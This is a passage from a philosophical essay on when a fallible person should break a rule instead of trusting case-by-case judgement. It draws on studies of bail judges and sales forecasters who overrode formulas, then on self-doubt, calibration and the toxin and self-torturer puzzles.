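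A judge might depart from the formula only because she is more lenient, not because she is worse at judging people. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with what the formula would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the formula. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. About 69 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to detain, although this figure has a wide margin of error.

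The judges even did worse than they would have done by releasing everybody. Among the 83 per cent of defendants who got out, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, but the researchers estimate that the rate for all defendants would have been 14.7 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures imply that only about 9 per cent of the people whom the judges kept in jail would have committed misconduct, so the judges were on average detaining the safer defendants. (This is a rough figure, since a small error in the 14.7 would change it a lot.)

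The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the formula, and they generally treated white and non-white defendants more equally too. This wasn't just luck, because judges' performance on the earlier half of their cases predicted their performance on the later half, with a correlation of 0.64. So the ability to spot exceptions exists, but it was rare in this city.

Evidence from medicine is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study, by Jason Abaluck and others, of treatment for atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. It found that differences between patients didn't justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors did no better than chance. But a 2022 study led by Amy Finkelstein found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do. They may do so because they know more, but the finding doesn't show that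 their departures are right.

Overriding worked best among people who forecast sales. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British companies, three manufacturers and a retailer. Software predicted the demand for each product, and staff could then change the prediction, for example because they knew about a coming promotion. Staff at the food manufacturer changed 91 per cent of the forecasts. Across the three manufacturers, the changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points, so on the whole the staff knew things that the software's predictions left out.

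### What separates good overrides from bad ones

This small average gain comes from some very good changes and some very bad ones. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues divided the manufacturers' changes by size and direction. A change counts as large here if it was bigger than the median for its direction, which was about 20 per cent for increases and 14 per cent for reductions.

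| | Upward changes | Downward changes |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes that were in the right direction | 55% | 63% |
| Large changes that were in the right direction | 74% | 79% |
| Average error, before and after the change | 29.1%, then 39.6% | 46.9%, then 26.6% |
| Median error, before and after the change | 20.2%, then 17.6% | 20.7%, then 15.7% |

Small upward changes were little better than tossing a coin. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that forecasters made many small changes just to show they were doing their job. People also readily find explanations for random movements in a graph. They mention a Nobel laureate who published a hypothesis to explain an odd movement in an economic series, but the movement came from an arithmetic error. Large changes take some nerve because senior managers will notice if they go wrong, so forecasters tend to make them only when they have reliable information.

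This is compatible with the earlier bell-curve example, in which an enormous apparent advantage was usually a sign of a blunder. The sheriff's +90 was the raw result of his calculation, while a forecaster settles on a change after considering how far to trust her information. Most of the large changes were also fairly ordinary in size. And the forecasters did overreact to news that seemed important. Fildes and colleagues found that the forecasts became more biased as the changes got larger.

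The upward changes resemble the sheriff's case in another way. They reduced the median error, so a typical one helped slightly, but a minority were so bad that the average error rose by about ten points. Someone who remembered her typical override would wrongly think that her overrides helped overall.

Fildes and Goodwin explain the difference between upward and downward changes by optimism. A forecaster who expects a promotion to go well hears the same thing from enthusiastic colleagues in sales, whereas nobody wants to predict a bad month without a good reason. If this is right, people should trust an exception less when they want to find it. A sheriff who wants a quick conviction is like the optimistic forecaster. But if his rule is to hold every suspect overnight, and he concludes that he should break it for a man whose release will enrage the crowd, he has more reason to trust that conclusion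 because it goes against his wishes.

Among the bail judges, Angelova and colleagues found no significant link between performance and years of experience, law degree, sex, race or politics. The only background that made a difference was police work, which made a judge about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. How often a judge overrode the formula made no difference, whereas in the hiring study the managers who made the most exceptions did worst. So someone can't infer that her exceptions are good just because she makes few of them.

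The better and worse judges used the facts in the formula in much the same way, and they overrode it for similar-looking defendants. They differed in how they used information the formula left out. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the worse judges gave more weight to race and other demographic facts. Court records also showed that the worse judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which doesn't predict misconduct very well.

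The worse judges were also more easily swayed by dramatic events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, and misconduct didn't measurably fall. Such an event is almost the reverse of a broken leg, because it is very hard to ignore but has hardly any bearing on the next defendant.

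These contrasts are only suggestive, because even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were too noisy to sort them reliably. The "better" group therefore contains every judge who was less than 90 per cent likely to be worse than the formula, and probably includes quite a few who were somewhat worse.

The forecasters did better when an override took some nerve, but studies of judges suggest that making overrides riskier for the person making them doesn't always improve them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, looked at judges facing competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow the formula when it recommended detaining a high-risk defendant. They went back to normal soon after the election, and misconduct changed little. Voters are more likely to hear about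 a released defendant who commits a crime than about a harmless one who stays in jail, so the election probably made judges more careful about their reputations without making them better at predicting.

Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, an account of this research, that the recommendations changed what judges did even when the formula's prediction of risk stayed the same, so the judges weren't responding to new information about the defendant. Albright thinks a recommendation can change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone against advice has more to explain if it goes badly than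 one who followed it. People may therefore keep or break a rule for reasons that have little to do with whether they have spotted an exception.

### Unseen outcomes and omitted goals

All these results depend on working out what would have happened otherwise, which is often hard. A company finds out how much it sold regardless of what it forecast, but a defendant in jail can't miss his court date or be arrested for a new crime outside, so nobody sees whether the judge was right to detain him. Angelova and colleagues calculate that, without assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the formula could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

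They narrowed this range by comparing judges. Defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants. The records of judges who release almost everyone therefore show how the defendants whom stricter judges detain would probably have behaved. The estimate of 90 per cent comes from extending the trend across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everybody. A more cautious version extends the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes the best or the worst about the remaining defendants. It still finds that at least 87 per cent of judges did worse than the formula.

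An individual judge can't tell from her own cases when to break a rule. She may well hear about it if someone she releases commits a crime, but she never finds out that someone she detained would have been harmless. She will therefore tend to conclude from experience that she should have been stricter.

Hoffman and colleagues had a different gap in their data. They could see whom a manager hired but not whom he had made offers to, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned him down would wrongly appear to have made an exception. They got similar results when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely but still possible.

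An override can also look like a mistake because the person is trying to do something else. The retailer's forecasters more than doubled the average error, from 32 to 65 per cent, when they adjusted forecasts upward. But Fildes and Goodwin found that the forecasters were estimating how much stock the shops would need to rarely run out, which is higher than the most likely level of sales. They had called these numbers forecasts without saying clearly what they were forecasting.

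The hiring managers could have a similar defence if they were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. However, the researchers had data on output per hour for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms, and they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. The bail judges might have cared more about serious crimes than about missed court dates, but 91 per cent of them still did worse than the formula when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The judges might also have had aims that the law doesn't allow, which are harder to rule out.

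Many people would say that the sheriff's calculation also leaves out a goal. If an innocent person has a right not to be framed, and that right matters apart from the consequences, a sheriff who refuses to frame him may be answering a different question from the one he answers by calculating. Comparing the refusal and the calculation by how much good they do would then be a little like grading the retailer's forecasters on a forecast they weren't making.

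### From formulas to moral rules

The people in these studies had an easier task than the sheriff in one respect, because the software's forecasts were often well off and left plenty of errors to find, whereas his rule is almost always right. The forecasters did best when they made large downward changes, which were in the right direction 79 per cent of the time. If the software's forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low overall, the forecasters were about 3.8 times as likely to make such a change when it was needed as when it wasn't. If the sheriff could spot exceptions that well, and 2 per cent of his cases were real exceptions, only about 7 per cent of his overrides would be justified. The sheriff in the earlier worked example had a reliability ratio of 9, more than twice as high, and still did better to keep his rule.

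Unlike the sheriff, the forecasters could override the software by a small amount. If the software predicts 100 and sales turn out to be 110, any revised forecast between 100 and 120 is an improvement. So a cautious change in the right direction is always safe, and about a third of the manufacturers' upward changes were of this kind. The sheriff may have an intermediate option, such as moving the suspect to another town until the crowd calms down, but in the end he has to either frame him or not.

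However, many exceptions to moral rules are much more like a broken leg than like a hunch about next month's sales. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch because she finds a neighbour lying unconscious on the stairs is relying on one fact that she can check and that nearly settles the matter. She also didn't want it to be true. Raz called this kind of case a clear mistake in a rule. The studies average over every kind of override, so they may include a few justified exceptions among many poor guesses, and they give no reason to keep the lunch date instead of helping the neighbour.

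A sheriff's judgement that framing someone would prevent a massacre is different, because it depends on predictions about a crowd, a trial and whether the secret will get out, most of which he can't check. The prospect of a massacre could also affect him the way violent cases affected the worse judges.

It is less clear how much the results depend on the kind of work. The hiring managers were filling simple jobs and generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues think a manager's own impressions may be worth more in skilled work, and mention research in which expert reviewers saw value in scientific proposals that wasn't apparent from CVs and other measures. Most of the judges did badly at bail decisions, which are also fairly complicated, and this weakens the argument that moral decisions need judgement more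 than forms because they are complicated.

None of these studies follows people who break promises or their own resolutions. Someone who limits herself to one glass of wine is following a rule that, unlike the formulas, hasn't been tested on thousands of cases, and it may be a bad rule. She also usually thinks of exceptions when she is tempted by the second glass. The nearest evidence is probably the forecasters' upward changes, because they were estimating something they hoped was true. More than a third of those changes were in the wrong direction.

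## Can a fallible judge know which rule to trust?

Researchers measured how accurate the bail judges and the sales forecasters were, but the sheriff has to assess his own accuracy. He keeps his rule because he estimates that real exceptions are rare and that he often sees them where there are none. If his judgement is too poor to decide about one suspect, it may also be too poor to make these estimates, and then he can't tell whether the rule is any better than case-by-case judgement. He could estimate how well he assesses his own reliability, but that estimate would be open to the same doubt.

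Nobody could believe anything if they had to settle such doubts first. *Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms* makes this point about appearances, the way things seem to a person. People can only gather evidence that their appearances are reliable through more appearances, so they have to begin by trusting themselves. This stops the regress for belief in general, but it doesn't help the sheriff much, because he finds his calculation about the suspect convincing and also finds it convincing that such calculations usually fail.

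### Why a rule-maker may judge better

In *The Gap*, Alexander asks whether people who need rules because they are fallible will "be equally fallible in formulating such rules". He thinks not, probably because rule-makers have more expertise or decide in better conditions.

The natural explanation for laws is that legislators know more than a sheriff, since they can study hundreds of cases and he sees only his own. *Psychological Elitism* (2026) challenges a similar claim to expertise by people who say they understand the unconscious causes of other people's judgements. The causes of a judgement are very hard to establish, so these people would have to show that their own reasoning is free of the distortions they find in everyone else's. Legislators who think that sheriffs frame people for convenience may themselves be reacting to one notorious case. But to justify a ban, they only need to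 know how often framing people turns out badly, not why sheriffs do it.

Douven and Kriegeskorte, in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, simulate communities whose members learn whom to trust without anyone telling them who the experts are. Each member gives more weight to peers who have outperformed her, and members come to defer to better performers. But this only works if people find out who was right, and the sheriff rarely finds out what would have happened if he had acted differently.

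The sheriff made his own rule, so he can't defend it by appealing to someone else's expertise. But if he chose it on a quiet day, with no suspect whose conviction would have suited him, he can argue that he judged under better conditions then than he does when deciding a case.

Some mistakes don't come from pressure. Suppose the sheriff thinks vagrants don't suffer much in prison. He will think so on quiet days too, and may adopt the rule "never frame anyone except a vagrant". Choosing a rule when he is calm protects him only from errors that come and go, not from those he always makes.

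Alexander also accepts that rule-makers make mistakes, but thinks they should still treat their decisions as final to some extent, because the consequences would otherwise be worse. This gives the sheriff another reason not to reconsider his rule while a crowd waits outside.

An inherited rule is harder to defend. Suppose the sheriff's predecessor left him two rules, never to frame anyone and always to lock up strangers overnight, and nobody remembers why. Hurd's defence of custom, that old rules have survived the test of time, applies equally to both. But a rule can last a long time without anyone testing it. *Why Bounded Rationality?* (Conlisk 1996), a survey of economic models in which thinking takes effort or is imperfect, lists conditions that help people learn the best way to act, including rewards, frequent practice, good feedback and stable circumstances. Conlisk also doubts that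 competition weeds out people who choose badly, as it may weed out firms, because people seldom die from failing to make the best choice.

A rule against eating a certain mushroom gets a quick and decisive test. A rule for locking up strangers could last a century whether or not it prevented a single crime. Most of the evidence about framing people comes from cases that came to light, so the ban on framing people has had a better test than the rule about strangers, but not a very good one.

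The sheriff can improve on this by testing himself. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who does logical proofs in her head and finds that they all lead to conclusions she already knew on other grounds. She can reasonably infer that she is good at such proofs. The sheriff could read old case files up to the day of the decision, write down what he would have done, and then read on to see what happened. The answers need to come from somewhere other than his own judgement.

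### How badly can people think of their own judgement?

Complete self-distrust is an unstable position, though a sheriff partway up the regress may be tempted by it. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish between an *unreliable* faculty, which doesn't track the truth very well, and an *anti-reliable* one, which tends to give wrong answers.

In their example of unreliability, a man's memory is getting worse. He would once have been 99 per cent sure that a student was called Sarah, but allowing for his memory he is only 90 per cent sure. Then he overhears somebody call her Kate. Suppose that he would be twenty times as likely to hear this if her name weren't Sarah. He is now 31 per cent sure that she is Sarah, but would be 83 per cent sure if he had ignored his failing memory. So people with an unreliable faculty should be less confident in the beliefs it produces,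 and other evidence should then change their minds more easily.

Anti-reliability is a stranger problem. Suppose the sheriff learns that his opinions about suspects, on yes-or-no questions, are wrong 80 per cent of the time. He concludes that this case is a real exception, then remembers his record and decides that it probably isn't. If the 80 per cent applied only to his first impressions, he could stop there, because reversing them would be a fairly reliable way to judge suspects. But if it applies to whatever he finally believes, his new opinion is probably wrong too, and he has to change his mind again.

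He can't settle on an opinion because a person's confidence already implies how likely he thinks he is to be wrong. If he is 70 per cent confident in a conclusion, and knows that he is, he must think there is a 30 per cent chance that it is false, and he can't coherently put that chance at 80 per cent. Since he leans towards whichever answer he finds more probable, he can never put the chance that he is leaning the wrong way above 50 per cent.

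The same limit applies to the squared measure of inaccuracy used for the pilots. The highest penalty anyone can expect is 0.25, at 50 per cent confidence, so nobody can expect to do worse than a person who answers "fifty-fifty" to everything. Egan and Elga prove similar limits on how mistaken people can reasonably think they are about a subject.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, describes Egan and Elga's example of a geologist, Professor X, who studies Professor Z's record and concludes that Z's views on geology are highly inaccurate. Her conclusion becomes odd only when she discovers that she is Z. Egan and Elga say that "she should do something about it", namely change her views until they are no longer so inaccurate.

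The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* objects that this leaves Professor X without a reason to change. If she only believes that she *used to be* an anti-expert, the belief doesn't count against what she thinks now. If she believes that she is one now, she is incoherent. But she formed most of her present views earlier, in the same way as the views that turned out to be wrong. She can believe that this way of forming views is bad and give up the views she formed that way, without having to think badly of the views she ends up with.

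The sheriff is in the same position. In the worked example, when his local calculation favours framing someone, it is wrong more than five times out of six, far worse than chance. He can coherently believe this because he no longer accepts the calculation once he has taken his record into account. He couldn't coherently believe the same about his all-things-considered judgement. So however far he pursues his doubts, to be coherent he must regard some judgement of his as no worse than chance, but this doesn't show that the judgement is any good.

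Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* discusses a case from Earl Conee in which even suspending judgement doesn't help. A neurologist knows of a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when their brains are not in it, and someone puts the device on her head. If she suspends judgement, she doesn't believe her brain is in that state, and it follows that it is. Conee thinks she may suspend judgement anyway and decline to draw the obvious inference. Roy Sorensen considers this a poor standard of rationality and thinks she should refuse to believe the device works on her, however strong the evidence.

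Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, denies that it is always irrational for people like us to consider ourselves anti-experts, and describes cases in which doing so makes real people more rational. The sheriff might be such a case if he can't shake off his conviction that the suspect should go to prison, even after reviewing his record. If he also believes that his convictions on such matters are usually false, his beliefs are incoherent, but he has a reason to leave the suspect alone. Without the second belief, he would be coherent but would frame an innocent man. Egan and Elga could accept this and still say, correctly, that he would be more rational if he gave up the conviction, but that doesn't help someone who can't give it up.

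### Which past cases count?

The sheriff's record is supposed to show how far to trust him, but he has to decide which past cases to count. Of the 116 cases that looked to him like exceptions, 18 really were. Suppose today's suspect is a stranger in town who has already confessed to another crime. Only three of the 116 cases had both features, and two of those were real exceptions. His success rate in similar cases is therefore either 15.5 or 67 per cent, depending on which cases count as similar. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*.

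It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to break a rule, because every case is unique if described in enough detail. The sheriff can keep adding details until his description excludes his past failures. Suppose he tries twenty pairs of features, each pair picks out three past cases, and no feature is related to whether an exception is real. The chance that at least one pair will pick out two or more real exceptions is still about 74 per cent.

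Always using the widest group would be a mistake too. In the earlier example, the sheriff did best by treating immediate threats to many lives separately. A narrower group is legitimate if the feature that defines it affects the outcome, but a tempted person is badly placed to judge this. Following Alexander's point about better conditions, the sheriff can list the features that would make a case special on a quiet day, before he knows which of them the next suspect will have. He has a reason to distrust any feature he thinks of only when he needs it.

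The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method for using such records called *recalibration*, which comes from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush. It uses a *calibration curve*, which shows how often a person's beliefs are true at each level of confidence. Psychologists find that most people, including eyewitnesses, are overconfident when their confidence is high. If the sheriff is 90 per cent confident that this is a real exception, but only 30 per cent of such cases have been real when he was that confident, he should lower his confidence to 30 per cent.

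This is a version of calibrationism, but Roush derives it from the widely accepted assumptions that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and that people should match their confidence in something to what they think its objective probability is. The method provides the reason to go from 99 per cent to 90 that was missing from the example of the failing memory. It can also make people more confident if they have been too cautious in the past.

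The curves differ between groups of people, professions and circumstances, and according to the encyclopedia nobody could collect enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of one person's curve. So recalibration doesn't remove the reference-class problem, but it does let the sheriff take a weighted average when he is uncertain which record is the right guide. If he thinks the wide record is 70 per cent likely to be right and the narrow one 30 per cent, he should be about 31 per cent confident that this is a real exception. If the stakes are equal, he should keep his rule. To justify breaking it, he would have to be more than 67 per cent sure that the narrow record, which contains three cases, was the better guide.

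Recalibrating his opinion once does not by itself commit the sheriff to recalibrating the result, and so on for ever. He shouldn't reuse the same curve, because it describes his uncorrected opinions. If he corrected 90 per cent to 30 and then looked up 30 on the curve, he would be correcting for the same faults twice. A second correction would need a record of how his corrected opinions had turned out. Until he has one, he has no particular reason to think that they are too high rather than too low.

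### Deciding how long to decide

Economists have a similar regress about how much to think before making a choice. Suppose someone has to choose a bicycle, which Conlisk would call problem P. Research takes time, so she also has to decide how much of it to do, a larger problem that Conlisk calls F(P). That decision takes time too, so she faces a third problem, F²(P), of deciding how long to spend deciding how much research to do, and the series has no obvious end. The statistician Leonard Savage suspected in 1954 that pursuing the matter was fruitless, and the economist Leif Johansen concluded in 1977 that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds".

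A small example suggests why the regress often does little harm in practice. Suppose a buyer who does no research can expect to lose £90 by choosing the wrong bicycle. Research reduces this expected loss to £90 divided by one plus the number of hours she spends on it, and her time is worth £10 an hour.

| Hours of research | Expected loss from a poor choice | Cost of her time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
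| 0 | £90 | £0 | £90 |
| 1 | £45 | £10 | £55 |
| 2 | £30 | £20 | £50 |
| 3 | £22.50 | £30 | £52.50 |
| 8 | £10 | £80 | £90 |

Two hours is best, but she loses at most £5 if she does one hour or three, so it would be silly to spend more than half an hour working out which is right. In this case the stakes shrink quickly as she goes up the regress. Conlisk warns that there is no reason to expect such sequences of problems to converge in general. He recommends that economists consider P and F(P) and ignore the rest, because the higher problems seem "overly convoluted".

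In 1964, William Baumol and Richard Quandt proposed that people should make *optimally imperfect* decisions, by thinking until the cost of a little more thought equals its expected benefit. Conlisk objects that deciding how much to think about a problem is often harder than solving the problem. If someone can't find the best bicycle, it is strange to assume that she can find the best amount of research to do before buying one. She might learn it by trial and error over many purchases, but only if the best amount stays about the same from one purchase to the next. Conlisk thinks that people must at some point rely on something other than optimising, such as learning or adaptation.

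The sheriff's regress is about error more than the time spent deliberating. Thinking for longer will tell the buyer more about bicycles, but it may only make the sheriff more convinced of a mistake. Still, as with her choice of hours, he loses little by choosing wrongly between the rule and his own judgement when the comparison is close enough to be difficult. At equal stakes, he should make exceptions only if his reliability ratio is above 49. If it were 40 and he wrongly thought it was above 49, he would lose about 4 units per 1,000 cases.

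A large enough mistake would lead the sheriff to wrongly give up his rule and lose 80 units per 1,000 cases. His actual ratio is 9, and he would have to overestimate it more than fivefold. Believing that he sees a false exception in one ordinary case in a hundred, when the truth is one in ten, would be enough. People who have never checked could easily believe that about themselves.

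## Conflicts that remain when the calculation contains no mistake

If the sheriff had the powers of Hare's archangel, he would know which suspects were real exceptions and would not need a rule to protect him from his own errors. But in some situations, even someone who calculates perfectly does worse, by her own standards, than someone who adopts a policy and sticks to it. Philosophers have mostly studied these situations through invented cases that rule out error.

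### A reward for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink, and she can keep it even if she then decides not to drink. A biochemist confirms the toxin's effects, and a lawyer checks the contract.

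Suppose she would pay $10,000 to avoid a day's illness. If she gets the money, she is $990,000 better off if she drinks and $1 million better off if she doesn't. So in the afternoon, drinking will gain her nothing and leave her $10,000 worse off. She can see this at midnight, and she can't intend to do something she knows she won't do. She might plan to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow, but someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink, so she gets nothing.

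The sheriff could escape his conflict by remembering how often he had been wrong. That wouldn't help here, because she is right that drinking would make her ill for no benefit.

Kavka doesn't let the person offered the million dollars use tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or signing a contract to give all her money to a political party she dislikes if she doesn't drink the toxin. He concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, any more than they can believe whatever they like, because intentions depend on reasons for acting. She would gain a million dollars by intending to drink, but she has no reason to drink. Kavka doesn't say what she should do. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model to find the best course of action and found that the resulting action is itself irrational.

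Ordinary cooperation can have the same structure. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) adapts David Hume's story about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and her neighbour's a week later. Both would do better harvesting the two fields together than working alone. But she is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so once he has helped her, helping him would only leave her worse off. She is a poor liar and he is a good judge of sincerity, so he knows she won't return the favour. Both therefore harvest alone, although neither has miscalculated.

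Newcomb's problem is another, contested case. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take a second box containing $1,000. The contents are fixed by the time you choose, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. Yet people who take only the closed box usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) treats cases like the two farmers' as Newcomb problems in which the chooser can already see the million.

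### One more step

Warren Quinn's self-torturer wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes it as having 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, with increases so small that he can't tell adjacent settings apart. Once a week he can compare all the settings and then either stay where he is or move up by one, for which he gets $10,000. He can never move back down. Every week it seems worth moving up, since he can't feel the change. If he always does, he ends up with $10 million and so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

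One response is that he must be making a mistake. Suppose the pain at each setting is equivalent to losing exactly $20 times the square of the setting's number.

| Setting where he stops | Money received | Cost of the pain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $20 | $9,980 |
| 250 | $2.5 million | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| 500 | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $20 million | −$10 million |

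An accurate calculator would stop at 250, because the next step would bring him $10,000 and cost him $10,020. On these figures, anyone who goes further is treating a real cost as zero, and the self-torturer's problem is an error like the sheriff's. But this requires him to value avoiding a change he can't feel at more than $10,000, and if what matters about pain is how it feels, it is hard to see why avoiding that change would be worth so much.

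In a talk in Toronto, Sergio Tenenbaum called this response the "hard-nosed solution", since it treats the self-torturer's preferences as irrational and requires him to change them (*What's a self-torturer to do*, The Varsity, 2009). Tenenbaum preferred a solution on which the self-torturer may stop somewhere when he faces the whole series of choices, but should always move up when he has only one choice to make. The same step would then be right on its own but optional, or even wrong, as part of a series.

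The hard-nosed solution doesn't work for a related case that *Writing Sample* takes from John Pollock. An immortal has a bottle of wine that gets better every day without limit. Whenever he thinks of opening it, he would do better to wait another day, but if he always waits, he will never drink it, which is the worst result. His preferences are consistent, so a sequence of correct comparisons can lead to a bad result even when nothing is wrong with the preferences behind them.

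Nobody has such a bottle, but White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, points out that people commonly face situations in which repeating an act does significant harm although each instance does almost none. Smoking is an example. These cases often involve error too, because a smoker who thinks one more cigarette will make no difference may be wrong about how many more they will smoke.

### Things that trying prevents

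Jon Elster gives spontaneity as an example of a good that people can't get by aiming at it. In *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, he applies the title phrase to states that can come about only through actions taken for other ends, because trying to bring them about prevents them. Chappell gives the more familiar example of sleep. Perfect judgement doesn't help an insomniac, who might know exactly what an hour's sleep is worth to him and still lie awake.

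The insomniac's case involves less conflict than the toxin puzzle. The best thing for him to do now is to put the question out of his mind, perhaps by listening to something dull, and, as Chappell notes, he can reach this conclusion even by local calculation. He never has to act against a calculation, as the woman with the toxin would if she drank it, because once the plan works he is asleep. Like Hooker's example of the two bicycles, cases like this show that calculating can be a bad activity, but they don't show that the best policy can require an act that isn't the best one available.

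Chappell also imagines a good, perhaps sainthood, that nobody can have if they have ever wanted it. Anyone who adopts an indirect plan for becoming a saint has already wanted to be one, so no policy would help them. This case therefore doesn't support following policies either.

### Carrying out the plan anyway

One way for the woman to win the toxin money would be to guarantee that she drinks. Gauthier imagines that the billionaire accepts a device that ties her to a couch overnight and pours the toxin into her mouth at the appointed time. The million dollars would be worth a miserable night and a day's illness. Gauthier then argues that if this is worth doing, simply deciding to drink is better still, because she gets the same money without the night on the couch.

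Edward McClennen calls this *resolute choice*. A resolute chooser carries out a plan because she resolved on it, even if she would choose differently when starting afresh. Unlike Bratman's or Holton's planner, she doesn't need to leave the question closed. She can look at the vial, see that drinking will do her no good, and still drink. McClennen sees this ability as an advantage of being rational. Greene quotes him describing his book as a brief for "rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability".

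According to Piper's *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen thinks that a plan should govern later choices only if the person can defend it both when she makes it and when she acts on it. His defense is that abandoning plans, or struggling over whether to abandon them, uses up resources that she values at both times. This defense works well for the self-torturer. If he has resolved to stop at setting 250, he can see at 250 that a habit of dropping such resolutions would take him to 1,000. It works less well in the toxin case, because by the afternoon the money has already been paid and refusing to drink wastes nothing. Piper thinks that resolute choice doesn't need this practical defense. On her reading, a person could even be guided by what she would have resolved if she had considered the matter earlier, though McClennen resists separating his view from practical advantages.

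Gauthier gives a more exact test. An act is rational if the best way of deliberating supports it, and the best way is the one that makes a person's life go best when she uses it, counting both the actions it leads to and those it makes possible. On this test, someone who has given a sincere assurance should compare how her life will go if she honours it with how it would have gone if she had given no assurance. If honouring it is at least as good, she should honour it. Otherwise she should do whatever is best now.

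The woman with the toxin should therefore drink, since she will be $990,000 better off than if she had never formed the intention. The farmer should help her neighbour. But someone who promises to meet a friend "come what may", forgetting that she has to prepare for an important interview, should break her promise, because she would have been better off never making it. Someone who offers $100 for an object worth that much to her, and then realises the seller would have taken $50, should still pay the $100, because she is no worse off than if she had made no deal.

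Threats usually fail the test. Suppose the two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it go to ruin if the other stops helping. If the threat fails and she carries it out, she will have no lane. If she had never made the threat, she would have maintained the lane alone, which she prefers. So she can't rationally carry it out, and if she knows this, she can't sincerely make the threat. For this reason, Gauthier withdrew his earlier defence of the rationality of nuclear retaliation.

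He then found that the test was too strict about risk. Suppose that the first farmer gets 5 if she harvests alone. If they help each other, she has an 80 per cent chance of getting 8 and a 20 per cent chance of getting 0, so she can expect 6.4. Her neighbour gets 9 alone, 10 if they help each other, and 0 if he helps her and she doesn't help him. If she promises to help only when she is lucky, he can expect 8 and will refuse. He will agree if she promises unconditionally. But if she is unlucky, keeping that promise will leave her with 0, less than the 5 she would have got by harvesting alone. By Gauthier's test she shouldn't keep it, so she can't sincerely make it and gets only 5.

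Gauthier solves this by applying the test to policies as well as to single assurances. If she makes ten such agreements, she can expect about 64 in total, compared with 50 if she always harvested alone. Even when she is unlucky, keeping her promise leaves her better off than if she had never adopted the policy, so keeping it is rational. This is a reason, unrelated to mistakes in calculation, to judge a decision by all the occasions on which someone would use the same method. Oddly, it also implies that the same act, with the same effects, can be rational for someone who has a policy and irrational for someone who made a one-off promise.

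Chappell's simpler version is that people shouldn't use any way of deciding that they couldn't endorse if they ignored which moment they were in. They should act and reason as they would recommend from a timeless standpoint. From that standpoint, one can see that "move up whenever the next setting is better" leads to the worst result if the self-torturer uses it every week. Chappell recommends picking any stopping point that is good enough. The choice may be arbitrary, but so is a hungry donkey's choice between two equally good piles of hay, and the donkey would be foolish to starve while looking for a reason to prefer one. The self-torturer shouldn't later take just one more step, because the same argument would justify every step after it.

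This answer is convincing for the self-torturer, because he gets the good result only if he actually stops, but in the toxin case the benefit comes from being disposed to drink. Chappell notices that someone might sincerely intend to drink, get paid, and then surprise herself by refusing. From a timeless standpoint, that would be the best result. So his principles support drinking only if a timeless adviser has to recommend a general way of deciding and can't recommend a surprising exception to it.

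### Parfit's denial

Parfit agrees that it can be rational to become the kind of person who would drink the toxin, but denies that this makes drinking it rational. His main example is a father who drugs himself to defeat a robber. Gauthier replies that the father's crazy behaviour is rational on anyone's view, because it is what convinces the robber that threats are useless.

In *Bombs and Coconuts*, Parfit changes the story to remove this benefit. The robber sees the father take the drug and already knows what it does. While the drug lasts, the father burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. These acts have only bad effects. If acts are rational whenever they come from a disposition that is worth having, the father is acting rationally. Parfit finds this very hard to believe and calls such acts "merely the unwelcome side-effects"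 of a useful state.

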